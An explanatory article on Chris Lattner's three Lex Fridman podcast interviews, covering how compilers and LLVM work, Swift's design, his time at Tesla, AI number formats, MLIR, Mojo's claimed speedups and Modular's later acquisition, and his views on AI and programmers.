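# Chris Lattner's three conversations with Lex Fridman, 2019 to 2023

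## What are the three conversations, and what do they say about compilers, Swift and Tesla?

Chris Lattner is an American software engineer who created LLVM and Swift. LLVM is the shared foundation of many modern compilers, which are programs that turn the code people write into instructions a particular chip can run. Swift is the language used to write most current iPhone apps. Lattner has been a guest three times on the podcast of Lex Fridman, who interviews scientists and engineers at length, and he had a different job each time.

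| Conversation | Published | Length | Lattner's job at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (episode 21) | May 13, 2019; recorded in March | over 1 hour 11 minutes | Senior director at Google, working on the software beneath its machine-learning tools |
| 2020 (episode 131) | October 18, 2020 | over 2 hours 37 minutes | Head of engineering and product at SiFive, a chip designer |
| 2023 (episode 381) | June 2, 2023 | 3 hours 38 minutes | Co-founder and chief executive of Modular, an AI software company |

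The first conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Chris Lattner* (2019), is largely a lesson in how compilers work. The second, *Chris Lattner* (2020), spends most of its first hour on what makes a programming language good. According to the podcast's outline, it then moves on to chip design, the pandemic, whether the universe is a quantum computer, and GPT-3, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that OpenAI had released that year. The third, *Chris Lattner* (2023), is mainly about Mojo, a programming language that Modular had announced a month earlier. AI as a subject in its own right gets little time in the third conversation, with less than fourteen minutes in total on ChatGPT, the danger of AI and the future of programming, according to the podcast's timestamps.

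Lattner's online résumé, *Chris Lattner*, covers his career around these dates. He began LLVM as a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where he arrived in 2000. He told Fridman that he had meant to get a master's degree in a year and go back to work, but stayed for five years because building LLVM was fun. Apple hired him in 2005, and by the time he left in January 2017 he ran its developer tools department of about 200 people. He spent five months at Tesla and then moved to Google, tweeting that "AI can't democratize itself (yet?)" when he announced the move. In January 2020 SiFive (2020) hired him to lead its platform engineering, and that summer he took over all engineering and product work on its RISC-V processors, which use an instruction set that any chip maker is free to adopt. He and Tim Davis founded Modular in January 2022. Qualcomm (2026), the phone chip maker, announced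 on July 29 that it had completed its purchase of Modular, and Lattner became an executive vice president at Qualcomm.

### How a compiler works

When Fridman asked in 2019 what LLVM was, Lattner began by explaining compilers. People have invented many languages so that they can write programs in terms that suit them, he said. Machines run binary instructions, and there are many kinds of machine: x86 chips in desktop computers, ARM chips in phones, graphics processors, and accelerators, which are chips built for a narrow class of work such as machine learning. A compiler translates a program from a language people write into instructions a machine can run, usually in three stages. The front end reads one language and checks the program against that language's rules. The optimizer rewrites the program to run faster, and the code generator turns the result into instructions for one kind of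 chip.

Lattner followed a loop through these stages in general terms. A small made-up one, in the style of the language C, makes the steps easier to see:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1)
    total = total + 2 * x;
```

The loop adds twice the value of `x` to `total`, `n` times. The front end first turns it into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program's grammar. The top node is the "for", and its children are the starting step (`i = 0`), the test (`i < n`), the increment and the body. The body is itself a small tree, with one node for the plus sign and another for the multiplication.

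The compiler then "lowers" the tree, as compiler writers put it, into an intermediate representation, a form that lies between the source language and the machine's instructions. LLVM's version is a control flow graph. In place of nesting there are blocks of very simple operations that run in order, with branches from one block to another:

```
start:  i = 0
        go to test
test:   if i < n, go to body; otherwise go to done
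body:   t = 2 * x
        total = total + t
        i = i + 1
        go to test
done:   (the rest of the program)
```

A reader of these blocks could not tell that the programmer wrote "for", or even C. Each language's peculiarities remain in its front end. Lattner's example was JavaScript, which has its own rules for which values count as false.

The optimizer works on the blocks in many separate passes; Lattner said LLVM has about 150. Two of the improvements he listed apply to this loop. Since `x` never changes while the loop runs, the compiler can move `t = 2 * x` into the `start` block and do the multiplication once instead of `n` times. It can also replace the multiplication by two with a shift of the binary digits one place to the left, which is simpler and gives the same answer.

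The compiler then chooses where to keep the numbers. A processor has a few very fast storage slots, called registers, and a large main memory that is much slower. Lattner pointed out that an x86 chip has only eight registers in some modes. The improved loop needs four of them, for `i`, `n`, `total` and `t`. If the rest of the program doesn't use `x` again, its register is free for something else as soon as `t` exists. Compilers track values like this and pay less attention to the names programmers gave them, so one variable may become four values with different lifetimes, some kept in registers, some in memory, and some recomputed whenever the program needs them. Good allocation matters most inside loops, because fetching a number from memory on each of millions of rounds makes the whole program very slow.

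The order of instructions also matters, because a modern processor works on several at once and stalls when one has to wait for another. Compilers therefore reorder instructions to keep the processor busy. They make many of these choices using hand-made rules of thumb, and Lattner already saw an opportunity to use machine learning there.

### Why rivals share LLVM

Only the front end depends on the language. With ten languages and ten kinds of chip, writing a separate compiler for every pairing would take a hundred compilers, whereas a shared design needs ten front ends, one optimizer and ten code generators. LLVM supplies the shared optimizer and the code generators. Swift, Rust and Julia compile through it, as do C, C++ and Objective-C by way of Clang, a front end that Lattner started at Apple on nights and weekends without telling anybody. Someone designing a new language only has to write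 a front end to benefit from years of other people's optimization work, and a chip maker that writes one code generator can support every language that uses LLVM.

Fierce competitors work on LLVM together. In the 2019 conversation, Lattner named Apple and Google, Intel and AMD, and AMD and Nvidia. He said they do it "not out of the goodness of their heart" but because good compilers serve their commercial interest and cost too much for even the largest company to want to build alone. Engineers with the right skills are also hard to find. The project's organization helps the companies work together too. Each area of the code has an owner, who makes sure that somebody reviews proposed changes, and hardware companies usually own the parts that concern their own chips. Lattner was still nominally at the top in 2019, but by then he spent more time settling technical disagreements than reviewing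 code.

Shared costs can't be the whole explanation, because much of the industry already used GCC, a free compiler, before LLVM existed. Lattner pointed to LLVM's design. He built it in pieces that others could swap, whereas GCC's parts depended on one another in ways that made it very hard to take one out and use it elsewhere. He recalled that he would write a register allocator, and then somebody "much smarter than me" would replace it with a better one. Sony used LLVM for the graphics in its film production, which nobody had planned for.

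Lattner said that LLVM had good versions of known algorithms, and that its importance did not lie in new compiler research. He thought LLVM and GCC produced programs so close in quality that the difference no longer mattered, and he acknowledged that Linux distributions still used GCC by default. But he claimed that a common standard had made things possible that would not otherwise have happened. That claim has held up well. *The LLVM Compiler Infrastructure* (2025), from the University of Illinois's Coordinated Science Laboratory, lists virtually all software on Apple's devices among LLVM's uses, along with Nvidia's graphics processors, many Android devices and Google's services. The LLVM project was still releasing new versions in September 2026, more than 25 years after Lattner arrived in Illinois.

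### Swift, and what could not be fixed in Objective-C

Swift grew out of the same work. Lattner's team was finishing Clang's first support for C++, whose specification he puts at about 1,400 pages, and the work left him thinking there had to be something better. He started Swift in July 2010, according to *Chris Lattner's Homepage*. He again worked in his spare time and didn't expect Apple to ever ship the result.

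Resistance to Swift inside Apple was mostly social. Apple wrote its software in Objective-C, an extension of C from the 1980s, and many of its engineers had taken their jobs because they loved the language. As Lattner remembered it, the prevailing view was that the iPhone had succeeded because of Objective-C, so replacing it seemed heretical. There was also a sensible objection that Apple could fix Objective-C's flaws instead of creating a new language.

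Memory safety was the deciding argument. C lets programs handle pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The language does little to stop a program from following a pointer to memory it has already given up, or past the end of a list. These mistakes cause crashes, corrupted data and bugs that take days to trace. A memory-safe language rules them out. Lattner argued that Objective-C could not become memory safe because its whole object system is built on C's pointers, and "if you get rid of the pointers, it's not Objective-C anymore".

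Apple did fix some of Objective-C's problems. In 2011 it added automatic reference counting, so programmers no longer had to decide by hand when to free an object's memory. Lattner counts that feature among his own achievements, so he was improving Objective-C while he built its successor. His case for Swift rests on the problems such improvements could not fix. Automatic reference counting removed a large class of mistakes, but Objective-C still had pointers.

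In both 2019 and 2020, Lattner returned to a principle behind Swift's design, the progressive disclosure of complexity. The idea, which he borrowed from user interface design, is that people should face complexity only when they need what it offers. A first program in Swift is one line that prints "hello world", while the Java equivalent makes a beginner type several words about classes and access rights that they won't understand for weeks. A Swift learner can go on to variables, then to conditions and loops, then functions, and much later to the features that people writing large libraries need. Experts can still manage memory by hand or write the software inside a device, but the tutorials don't start with that.

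In the 2020 conversation, Lattner argued against making a language as small as possible, because large programs are inherently complex and any complexity the language does not handle turns up somewhere else. His example was JavaScript, which had no built-in way to package code, so programmers built an ecosystem of outside tools. He did not care much about braces, tabs and semicolons, which programmers like to quarrel over. He would judge a language by how quickly people can get something done with it, including the time they spend debugging.

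Value semantics, one of the features he was proudest of in 2020, is about debugging in this sense. Suppose a program has an array (a list of values) containing 1, 2 and 3, and passes it to a function that adds a 4. In Python the function receives a reference to the array, in effect its address, so there is still only one array. When the function returns, the caller's array has four items, whether or not the programmer expected it. The function may also store the array for later use, because its programmer assumed that no other code had access to it. If the caller then adds a 5, the stored array changes too.

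Programmers protect themselves by cloning, or copying, data whenever they are unsure whether other code is also using the original. Cloning a large array takes time and may be unnecessary. Worse, programmers have to know enough about how other people's code works to tell where a clone is needed. Lattner told Fridman that users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, run into this problem with tensors, the grids of numbers on which neural networks operate.

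In Swift, an array behaves like a number in mathematics. If a function receives an array of three items and adds another, the function has four items and the caller still has three. Copying the array every time would be slow, so Swift uses a technique called copy on write. The function and the caller share one array in memory as long as they only read it, and Swift makes a second copy when one of them changes it. If there is only one reference to the array, Swift changes it in place without copying. Java makes its text strings safe in a different way, by not allowing them to be changed once they exist, so joining two strings generally means creating a third.

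Fridman had expected Swift's method to have a hidden drawback. Lattner admitted to a small one, which programmers sometimes notice in very low-level code, but he defended the method as a default that suits most people most of the time.

### Five months at Tesla

Lattner joined Tesla on January 30, 2017, to run the software for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and left on June 20. Tesla was moving between two generations of equipment. Cars with "hardware 1" used a vision system from a supplier, Mobileye, to interpret the camera's pictures, while cars with "hardware 2" needed one that Tesla was building itself. Fridman called this starting from scratch and thought it among the bravest engineering decisions in the history of the car industry. Lattner was more measured, saying that the switch was urgent and very hard but that the team could draw on what it had learned from hardware 1.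 He was impressed that the team had got the older equipment to keep cars in their lanes, when it was designed for simple features such as cruise control that adjusts to traffic.

The first software for hardware 2 did little and would not steer above 45 miles an hour on highways. Lattner says his team put out seven major releases in under five months and brought the new cars roughly level with the old ones, and in some respects ahead. Tesla said publicly that he "wasn't the right fit", Fortune (2017) reported. Both accounts can be true, since a manager can deliver releases and still fall out with a company, but the account of success comes from Lattner himself. He has not given a reason for leaving in his conversations with Fridman or on his résumé.

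In 2019 Lattner said that turnover at Tesla was the highest he had ever seen in a company, and "a bit of a shock". He was mainly comparing it with Apple, where he had spent more than eleven years, so the remark is better evidence of the contrast between those two firms than of turnover across the industry. He also praised Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He said that plenty of people can announce on a street corner that they are going to Mars, but Musk gets talented people to believe in such a future and then to build the path to it. But he added, "I don't respect all of his methods", without saying which ones he meant.

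Fridman opened the 2020 conversation by asking Lattner to compare Musk with Steve Jobs and with Jeff Dean, the engineer who led Google's AI work. Lattner said Jobs and Musk were both visionary and demanding, but Jobs was more interested in how a product feels to its users, and Musk in technology and where its exponential trends lead. He cautioned that he had worked much less with Jobs. He described Dean as very kind, not a "CEO type", and a leader who builds things himself and draws others in.

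### The string library

Lattner had worked for Apple, which was secretive, and then for Google, which gave important software away. In 2019 Fridman asked him about the difference while discussing TensorFlow, Google's software for building and training neural networks. Google had made it open source, so anyone could read, use and change the code. Lattner preferred Google's approach. He thought it perfectly rational for a business to care about money, but he argued that the money doesn't come from basic code. "It's not your string library that's the thing that's gonna make you money", he said. A string library is the code that handles text, which every program needs. Customers pay for the features built on top of such code, so a company loses little by sharing it and may gain the help of outsiders.

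LLVM is the best evidence for this view, since Apple paid for much of the early work and companies such as Google later assigned their own engineers to it. Swift followed the pattern when Apple open-sourced it in December 2015. The argument doesn't require companies to open all their code, though. In 2020 Lattner thought it made "total sense" for Apple to keep SwiftUI, its framework for building the visible parts of an app, proprietary and on its own platforms, because that layer sets Apple's products apart.

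Lattner recognized that releasing TensorFlow as open source was harder to justify than releasing a string library, because machine learning was close to the center of Google's business. He could easily imagine another company refusing to give such software to competitors, who might use it to move faster. He called Google's decision, made before he joined, "a profoundly brilliant insight" that had changed the whole field and been fantastic for Google. He gave no figures to show the benefit to Google, where he was a senior director at the time. He planned to follow the same principle with MLIR, the compiler project for machine learning that he had just presented, which was to become open source within a couple of months. Google later gave it to the LLVM Foundation.

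## What did Lattner think AI hardware and software were missing?

In all three conversations, Lattner argued that shared compilers and languages could make programs work across different AI chips, as LLVM had done for ordinary processors. Companies kept building new chips for AI, each with its own software, and a program written for one chip often ran badly on another, or not at all. MLIR was one of his several attempts to solve this problem.

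### A number format for neural networks

Lattner went to Google in 2017 to help with the TPU (tensor processing unit), the company's accelerator for neural networks. By 2019 Google was on the third generation, a liquid-cooled machine that he put at 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion arithmetic operations a second. A chip can take years to produce, and the algorithms change in the meantime, so its designers have to guess what researchers will want. Google therefore designed the chip, the compiler and the algorithms together, and Lattner gave the number format bfloat16 as an example.

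Computers store fractional numbers in a kind of scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the mantissa (6.02) holds the precision and the exponent (23) sets the size. Chips do the same in binary, and each format divides its bits between the two parts differently:

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Mantissa bits squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| float16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
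| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

The mantissa figures count a leading 1 that the chip doesn't need to store, and one more bit in each format holds the sign.

Lattner's rule was that the chip area and time a multiplier needs grow with the square of the mantissa's length but only in proportion to the exponent's. Mantissas are multiplied digit by digit, as in long multiplication, which takes 8 × 8 = 64 small multiplications for two eight-digit numbers, whereas exponents only need adding. By this rule, a bfloat16 multiplier needs about half as much area and time as a float16 one and a ninth as much as a float32 one. The savings for a whole chip are smaller because it does more than multiply.

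Bfloat16 is imprecise, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. But it covers the same range as float32, up to roughly 3 × 10³⁸, while float16 stops at 65,504. Range matters more than precision in training, which relies on gradients, the many small corrections that improve a network. If a gradient is too small for the format, it becomes zero and the network learns nothing from it. Lattner mentioned theories that less precise arithmetic also helps networks handle new data, but he thought the lower cost was reason enough to use it.

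Bfloat16 came from researchers who wanted to compress the data that machines exchanged during training, and Google then built it into the chip. Lattner said this mix of hardware, compiler and algorithm work was something "only Google can do", but Intel, Arm and Nvidia all later adopted the format.

### Swift for TensorFlow

Lattner thought of TensorFlow as a compiler, because it takes a model and makes it run fast on a particular chip. Most people used it through a Python library, and a library can't change the language itself. With Swift for TensorFlow, Google tested what a team could do if it was free to change everything, including the language.

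One of the main additions was automatic differentiation. To train a network, software has to work out how the error would change if each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, changed slightly. Here is a network with one weight, `w`, which should turn the input `x` into the answer `y`:

```
p = w * x        (the prediction)
e = p - y        (how far off it is)
loss = e * e     (the error to reduce)
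```

If `w` is 3, `x` is 2 and `y` is 5, the prediction `p` is 6, the error `e` is 1 and the loss is 1. The chain rule of calculus then works backwards from the loss. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × `e` = 2 as `e` changes, `e` changes one for one with `p`, and `p` changes at a rate of `x` = 2 as `w` changes. Multiplying these rates gives 4, so a small increase in `w` would raise the loss by about four times as much, and training should lower `w`. Real networks can have billions of weights, so writing the backward steps by hand would be tedious.

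Lattner said Fortran programmers had tools for automatic differentiation decades ago and found many ways to make the backward calculation fast and numerically stable. Those techniques work on whole functions. Many researchers prefer "eager" execution, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, so the software processes only one operation at a time. A compiler can analyze the whole function, so Lattner wanted it to do the differentiation. Swift's types would also let the compiler work out which parts of a program to send to an accelerator. The team added two features to Swift that made it simple to import Python libraries, so users could keep using them.

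Google ended Swift for TensorFlow in early 2021. In the 2023 conversation, Lattner joked that it had been a good idea "except for the Swift and except for the TensorFlow part". Machine-learning programmers were happy with Python, and TensorFlow at the time was not set up for eager execution. But he thought some of the research had lived on. In 2018 he had given a talk about extracting the part of a program that an accelerator can run, which he said is basically what PyTorch 2 does. The two approaches are similar, but he gave no evidence that PyTorch's developers got the idea from his team.

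### MLIR

In 2019, TensorFlow contained several compilers, including Google's XLA, Nvidia's TensorRT and Intel's nGraph. They solved similar problems for different hardware but shared little code. MLIR was meant to give them common parts.

LLVM could not do this job alone, because its intermediate representation is close to the machine. In LLVM's form, an instruction to multiply two matrices becomes a set of loops over single numbers, which is little use to a chip with a circuit for multiplying whole matrices. MLIR lets a compiler describe the program at several levels, for example as operations on whole matrices, then on smaller blocks, then on vectors, and finally in LLVM's form. A chip maker can take over compilation at whichever level suits its hardware.

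MLIR has done much better than Swift for TensorFlow. Triton, the GPU programming system that PyTorch 2 relies on, uses MLIR. Mojo also uses it, according to a 2023 talk by Lattner and two colleagues quoted in *Mojo 1.0* (Tsai, 2026). Lattner told Fridman in 2023 that MLIR was "a way better system than LLVM was".

### The end of free speed

At SiFive, Lattner saw the problem from the chip maker's side. Fridman asked him in 2020 whether Moore's law, the steady growth in how many transistors fit economically on a chip, was dead. Lattner agreed with David Patterson, a pioneer of computer architecture, that it was dead as a law about cost, and with the chip designer Jim Keller that physics still allowed plenty of progress. But he said many people took the law to mean that the same program would run twice as fast on a new computer a year or so later, which was no longer true. Newer chips offered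 more cores and specialized accelerators, which help only if programmers write their software differently.

Lattner expected many more custom chips. Most companies can't afford to design one, so they buy a chip made for somebody else and pay for silicon they don't use. The design tools came from three large companies, didn't work well together and needed "tons of duct tape". SiFive hoped to make designing a chip cheaper and quicker.

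RISC-V addressed a different risk, that of depending on one company's chips. Hewlett-Packard had many customers for servers that used its own instruction set, PA-RISC, but then moved to Intel's Itanium, which did poorly. Customers who had built software and products around the old chips were stuck. A company that builds on RISC-V can buy its next processor from another supplier. Lattner's argument was good, but it was also a sales pitch, since he told listeners while making it that SiFive's designs were the best.

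Lattner thought more kinds of chip would make the software problem worse. His example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. A CUDA programmer writes what looks like code for a single item, and the system runs it on perhaps a thousand items at once. Lattner liked that simplicity, but he said "we don't have one world that scales", since CUDA was still separate from C, with its own tools and way of thinking.

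Lattner distrusted one possible solution, a compiler that finds parallel work in ordinary code by itself. Such a compiler may recognize a pattern and make a program ten times faster, but then the programmer adds a small feature, the pattern disappears, and the program slows down again without the programmer knowing why. Neural networks are easier to parallelize because their operations apply to whole tensors, which gives the compiler much more freedom to divide them up. TensorFlow could spread one model over 1,024 TPU nodes. Even so, Lattner said that running neural networks fast was hard and that not all the existing systems were great, "including the ones I helped build". When Fridman pressed him to bet on where the biggest gains would come from, he declined because progress was happening at every level, from smaller transistors to better training methods.

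### Python on top, C++ underneath

By 2023 Lattner had founded Modular to work on this. He explained that the first versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch mostly ran on CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and that engineers hand-wrote a routine, called a kernel, for each operation on each kind of chip. Since then the number of operations had grown to about 2,000, and he guessed that there were thousands of kinds of hardware. Intel and Nvidia could pay hundreds of people to keep rewriting kernels, but smaller chip makers could not.

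Combining operations greatly increases the number of kernels needed, because every combination needs its own. A typical layer of a network multiplies two matrices and then replaces every negative number in the result with zero. If two separate kernels do this, the first has to write its result to memory and the second has to read it back. A fused kernel zeroes the negative numbers before writing anything, which saves a lot of time because accelerators often spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic.

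Lattner had helped push the industry toward compilers that generate fused kernels, but he now saw a drawback: only compiler engineers could extend them. The people who best understand an unusual chip or a new numerical method are often not compiler engineers, so he wanted a language that would let those people write fast kernels themselves.

AI software was also split between languages. Libraries usually have a Python interface with fast C++ code underneath, and a debugger for one language can't step into the other. Companies split their teams in the same way, with researchers building a model in Python and another team rewriting it for use in a product. If the model was too slow or a tool crashed, it went back to the researchers, and Lattner estimated that each exchange took three weeks of meetings. He described a software executive who wondered why deploying a model took 45 people. Lattner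 was selling a product meant to fix these problems and gave no broader figures, but the two-language design of TensorFlow and PyTorch is easy to see in their code.

Lattner meant Mojo to replace both languages. After Swift for TensorFlow, he would not ask people to leave Python. He promised that Mojo would become a full superset of Python, so any Python program would also be a Mojo program. Programmers could then add types and other features where they needed speed. He wanted to avoid another migration like the one from Python 2 to Python 3, which had taken years.

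### Where the 35,000-fold speedup came from

Fridman's introduction in 2023 credited Mojo with speedups of "over 30,000x" over Python, and Modular advertised 35,000. Lattner explained the gain as a series of steps:

| Step | Why it helps | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the program | No interpreter has to read each instruction as the program runs | 2 to 10 times |
| Declare types | Numbers can stay in registers | About 10 times more |
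| Use vector instructions | The processor handles several numbers at once | Up to 4, 8, 16 or 32 times |
| Use all the cores | Parts of the job run side by side | Up to the number of cores |

Standard Python stores even a whole number as an object in memory, with a header and a count of how many places refer to it. The program has to follow a pointer to reach the number and keep the count up to date. If the programmer declares that a value is a 64-bit integer, Mojo's compiler can drop the header, the count and the pointer.

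The gains multiply. A tenfold speedup from each of the first two steps, combined with processing eight numbers at a time on each of 40 cores, would make the program 10 × 10 × 8 × 40 = 32,000 times faster.

Few programs benefit from every step. Modular's benchmark was a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each point in the picture, it repeats a short calculation until the result grows large or it reaches a limit on repetitions. The points don't depend on one another and the program fetches almost no data, so the work is easy to divide among vectors and cores. In Modular's launch figures, a C++ version without vector instructions was 5,000 times faster than Python. Mojo was about seven times faster than that version, but C++ programmers can use vector instructions too.

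Ordinary programs gain far less. Lattner said people who moved small pieces of Python into Mojo unchanged could get them to run 12 times faster. If a program spends half its time waiting for a disk, or inside a library already written in C, even infinitely fast Mojo code can only halve the total running time. Lattner compared Mojo with Python 3.11, which was 15 to 20 percent faster than its predecessor, and said that "35,000 times is better". The comparison was unfair to Python's developers because their figure described a wide range of programs, while his came from one program that suited Mojo perfectly.

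Autotuning was supposed to make the last part of this work automatic. Fast matrix code cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in a chip's quick local memory. Blocks that are too small waste some of that memory, while data from blocks that are too large spills into slower memory, and the program may then run at a half or a tenth of its best speed. The right size differs from chip to chip. With autotuning, a programmer would list some candidates, say 32, 64 and 128, and the compiler would time each on the actual machine, build the fastest into the program and save the result for next time. Lattner acknowledged that other systems already did this.

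### Mojo and Modular in late 2026

Modular released Mojo 1.0 on August 11, 2026, promising that later 1.x versions would mostly add features without breaking existing code. A week later, Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* announced the publication of the compiler's source code, which the company had kept closed for four years. Modular uses the language every day in its own commercial products. So Lattner delivered a working language on the open terms he had long favored.

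Lattner did not deliver the Python superset. In 2023 he thought automatic conversion of Python code might be ready in a year and a half or two years. But Mojo 1.0 programmers declare variables with `var`, which Python does not use, so ordinary Python code has to be changed to become Mojo code. On its website, Modular now describes Mojo as "the systems language for the AI era" and offers more limited compatibility, with Mojo programs able to import Python libraries. In 2023 Lattner had called this a stopgap, since imported libraries run no faster than before.

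Modular also appears to have removed Mojo's built-in autotuning well before 1.0, though the 2023 talk that Tsai quotes still listed it as a feature.

Mojo's speed on GPUs has held up better under outside testing. In 2025 William Godoy and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared it with Nvidia's and AMD's own programming systems on four scientific workloads. Mojo was competitive on workloads limited by memory speed. It was slower on some dominated by arithmetic and, on AMD chips, also when many threads had to update the same value. These results are respectable for a young language but far from speedups in the thousands.

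Modular was founded on the bet that AI "would not run on one kind of silicon forever", as the company's *ModCon 2026* (2026) puts it. Lattner was right that chips would multiply, but software shared across them has not displaced Nvidia's. In 2025, on the trading firm Jane Street's podcast, Signals and Threads, he was still arguing for an ecosystem "where one vendor doesn't control everything". In June 2026, *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B*, from the news agency ANI (2026), still described Nvidia's CUDA as dominating this kind of software.

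Qualcomm agreed to pay about $3.9 billion in stock for Modular, so at least one large company thinks the approach has a future. But a chip maker now owns a company that had offered customers independence from any one chip maker. Those customers face the risk Lattner described in 2020, that an owner's priorities may change. Mojo's open-source license gives them some protection, because others could continue the language without Qualcomm. MAX, Modular's system for running AI models, already had open-source kernels, models and serving software. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* announced a release that also lets developers modify and extend the remaining core parts, including those that connect MAX to different chips.

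## Did Lattner expect AI to replace programmers?

Lattner did not expect AI to replace programmers. He told Fridman in 2023 that language models would take over routine coding and that the world would have more programmers, though many might not call themselves that. In 2026, when AI agents could write a whole compiler, he still did not believe that "coders are out of a job". The two did not discuss this in 2019, when Lattner talked about machine learning as a tool for compiler writers.

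### Magic numbers

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Lattner called the rules of thumb in compilers "hokey hand-rolled heuristics". He said they work well on particular benchmarks but don't generalize, and that they are full of "magic numbers". LLVM has one for inlining, which means copying a function's code into the place where a program calls it. Inlining saves the time of the call but can make the program bigger, so LLVM gives each possible copy a penalty score and normally makes the copy only if the score is below 225, a limit that no theory shows to be right for every program.

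Lattner thought machine learning could make such choices better, whether the goal was speed, memory use or a smaller program. Researchers had already tried brute-force search and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but mostly on small problems such as finding the fastest way to multiply matrices on one GPU. The survey *Machine Learning in Compilers* (2020) supports his complaint. It describes many compiler optimizations as "out of date or poorly tuned". In 2021 Mircea Trofin and colleagues at Google reported in *MLGO* that they had put a learned inlining policy into LLVM. It made programs up to 7 percent smaller than LLVM's own size-reducing rules did. Lattner was right that machine learning could improve these choices, and gains of this size help compiler writers without replacing them.

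### One more way to program

In 2020 Fridman brought up Software 2.0, the name that Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had given to programs learned from data instead of written by hand. Before disagreeing, Lattner summarized Karpathy's argument that much hand-written code is ad hoc and untested, so engineers get better results if they replace more and more of it with trained networks. Lattner accepted this for some problems. He said nobody should write a cat detector or a translation system in C, because what people see and say is so hard to put into rules.

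He even granted that learned models could replace all code, calling this "provably true". He was presumably referring to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network or that the network will be small enough to use. An approximation is also inadequate for tasks that need exact results, such as calculating a bank balance.

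Lattner's own objection was mainly about the computing and energy required. His example was a bootloader, the code that starts a computer, which nobody would build as a deep learning model. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every word or piece of a word, or about 350 billion operations. An ordinary processor adds two whole numbers with one instruction. A small network trained only to add would use far less computing than GPT-3, but it would still waste energy.

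He also worried about robustness, because models pick up biases from their data and a new version may fail on cases the old one got right. He agreed with Karpathy that deep learning needed the same testing and careful releases as ordinary software, since a wrong classification could hurt somebody.

Lattner saw machine learning as one more programming paradigm, a style that suits some problems and not others. In the 1980s object-oriented programming, which organizes a program around bundles of data and the operations on them, was so fashionable that people wanted everything to be an object. They neglected the older style of functional programming, and later found that the two worked well together. Lattner expected a similar mixture with AI. For example, a robot might use a trained network to choose a movement and ordinary code to control its arm.

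He has kept to this view. In Refactoring Podcast's *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now* (2026), he again called AI "just another programming paradigm" and said that for loops were not going away. Coding agents are evidence for his view, since they are language models that edit ordinary code and run ordinary compilers. But his argument is about whether people will still use conventional programs, and AI could write all of those programs.

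### GPT-3 and the Fibonacci numbers

Fridman asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 could write Swift. Lattner guessed that it had not seen enough Swift to be useful, but he said a model of the same kind trained on source code "could definitely do that". Within a year, OpenAI had trained a GPT model on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues reported that it solved 28.8 percent of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

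The harder problem, Lattner thought, was telling the model what to write. He imagined that a person would supply the outline of a program, with a hole for the model to fill, and some assertions, which are checks that must come out true. Fridman suggested the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In Python, Lattner's arrangement might look like this:

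```
def fib(n):
    (the model fills this in)

assert fib(0) == 0
assert fib(1) == 1
assert fib(5) == 5
```

Suppose the model fills the hole with `return n`. That is valid Python and it passes all three checks, because the number in position 5 happens to be 5. It is also wrong, since position 10 should hold 55. If the person adds that check, the model's answer fails and the model has to try again. Lattner wanted a system to do this automatically and "hill climb" towards more correct code, perhaps by reinforcement learning, but he didn't know of one. A later attempt might be:

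```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

This version passes all four checks, but showing that it works for every `n` takes a proof. At the start, `a` and `b` hold the numbers in positions 0 and 1. Each round moves `b` into `a` and puts the sum of the two old values into `b`, so both variables move one position along the sequence. After `n` rounds, `a` holds the number in position `n`.

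Lattner said that correctness would need "theorem proving kind of things", and he didn't think GPT models were heading that way. He saw a lot of pattern matching in GPT-3 and little of the step-by-step reasoning that proofs need. Fridman wondered whether a model could write its own tests. Lattner thought people would write them, because "the tests are the requirements". He said the subject was "way beyond my experience" and that he had not seen a demonstration Fridman described, in which GPT-3 turned a request for a red button into working HTML.

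### The answer in 2023

ChatGPT was six months old at the time of the 2023 conversation. Fridman said that language models predicted the code he was about to write so well that he wondered what he was contributing. Lattner began his answer with "I don't know where it all goes". He pointed out that models were very good at standard job interview puzzles, such as reversing a linked list, because the internet is full of solutions, but he acknowledged that they could also generalize from those examples.

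But Lattner said that building a product also means working with people and understanding their problem. Customers may ask for a faster horse when they need a car. He didn't think programmers had to compete with language models, and compared using the models to delegating rote work. He did not think this meant "we're gonna be done with coding".

He also had reservations about reliability, because a model's inventions are welcome in creative writing but not in code that a company is about to ship. He suggested that one model might write the specification and a different kind of network the code, perhaps with help from systems that reason in something like proofs. This still didn't answer the question he had raised in 2020 of how a person tells the machine what to do. He thought compilers could contain language models, but the models were expensive to run and compilers have to be fast.

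Fridman also asked about AI models writing Mojo. Lattner saw no need to design Mojo for them. He said that nobody designed English for machines and models had learned it anyway, so they would learn whatever keywords his team chose. He described a programming language as an intermediate representation between a person and a computer. In 2019 he had emphasized other programmers more, saying that a language records what a programmer wanted so that others can maintain the program later.

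Some programmers no longer accept that reason. In *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, Huntley (2026) wrote that he had not written code by hand in two years. If a maintainer can ask a model what a program does, it matters less whether the language is pleasant to read.

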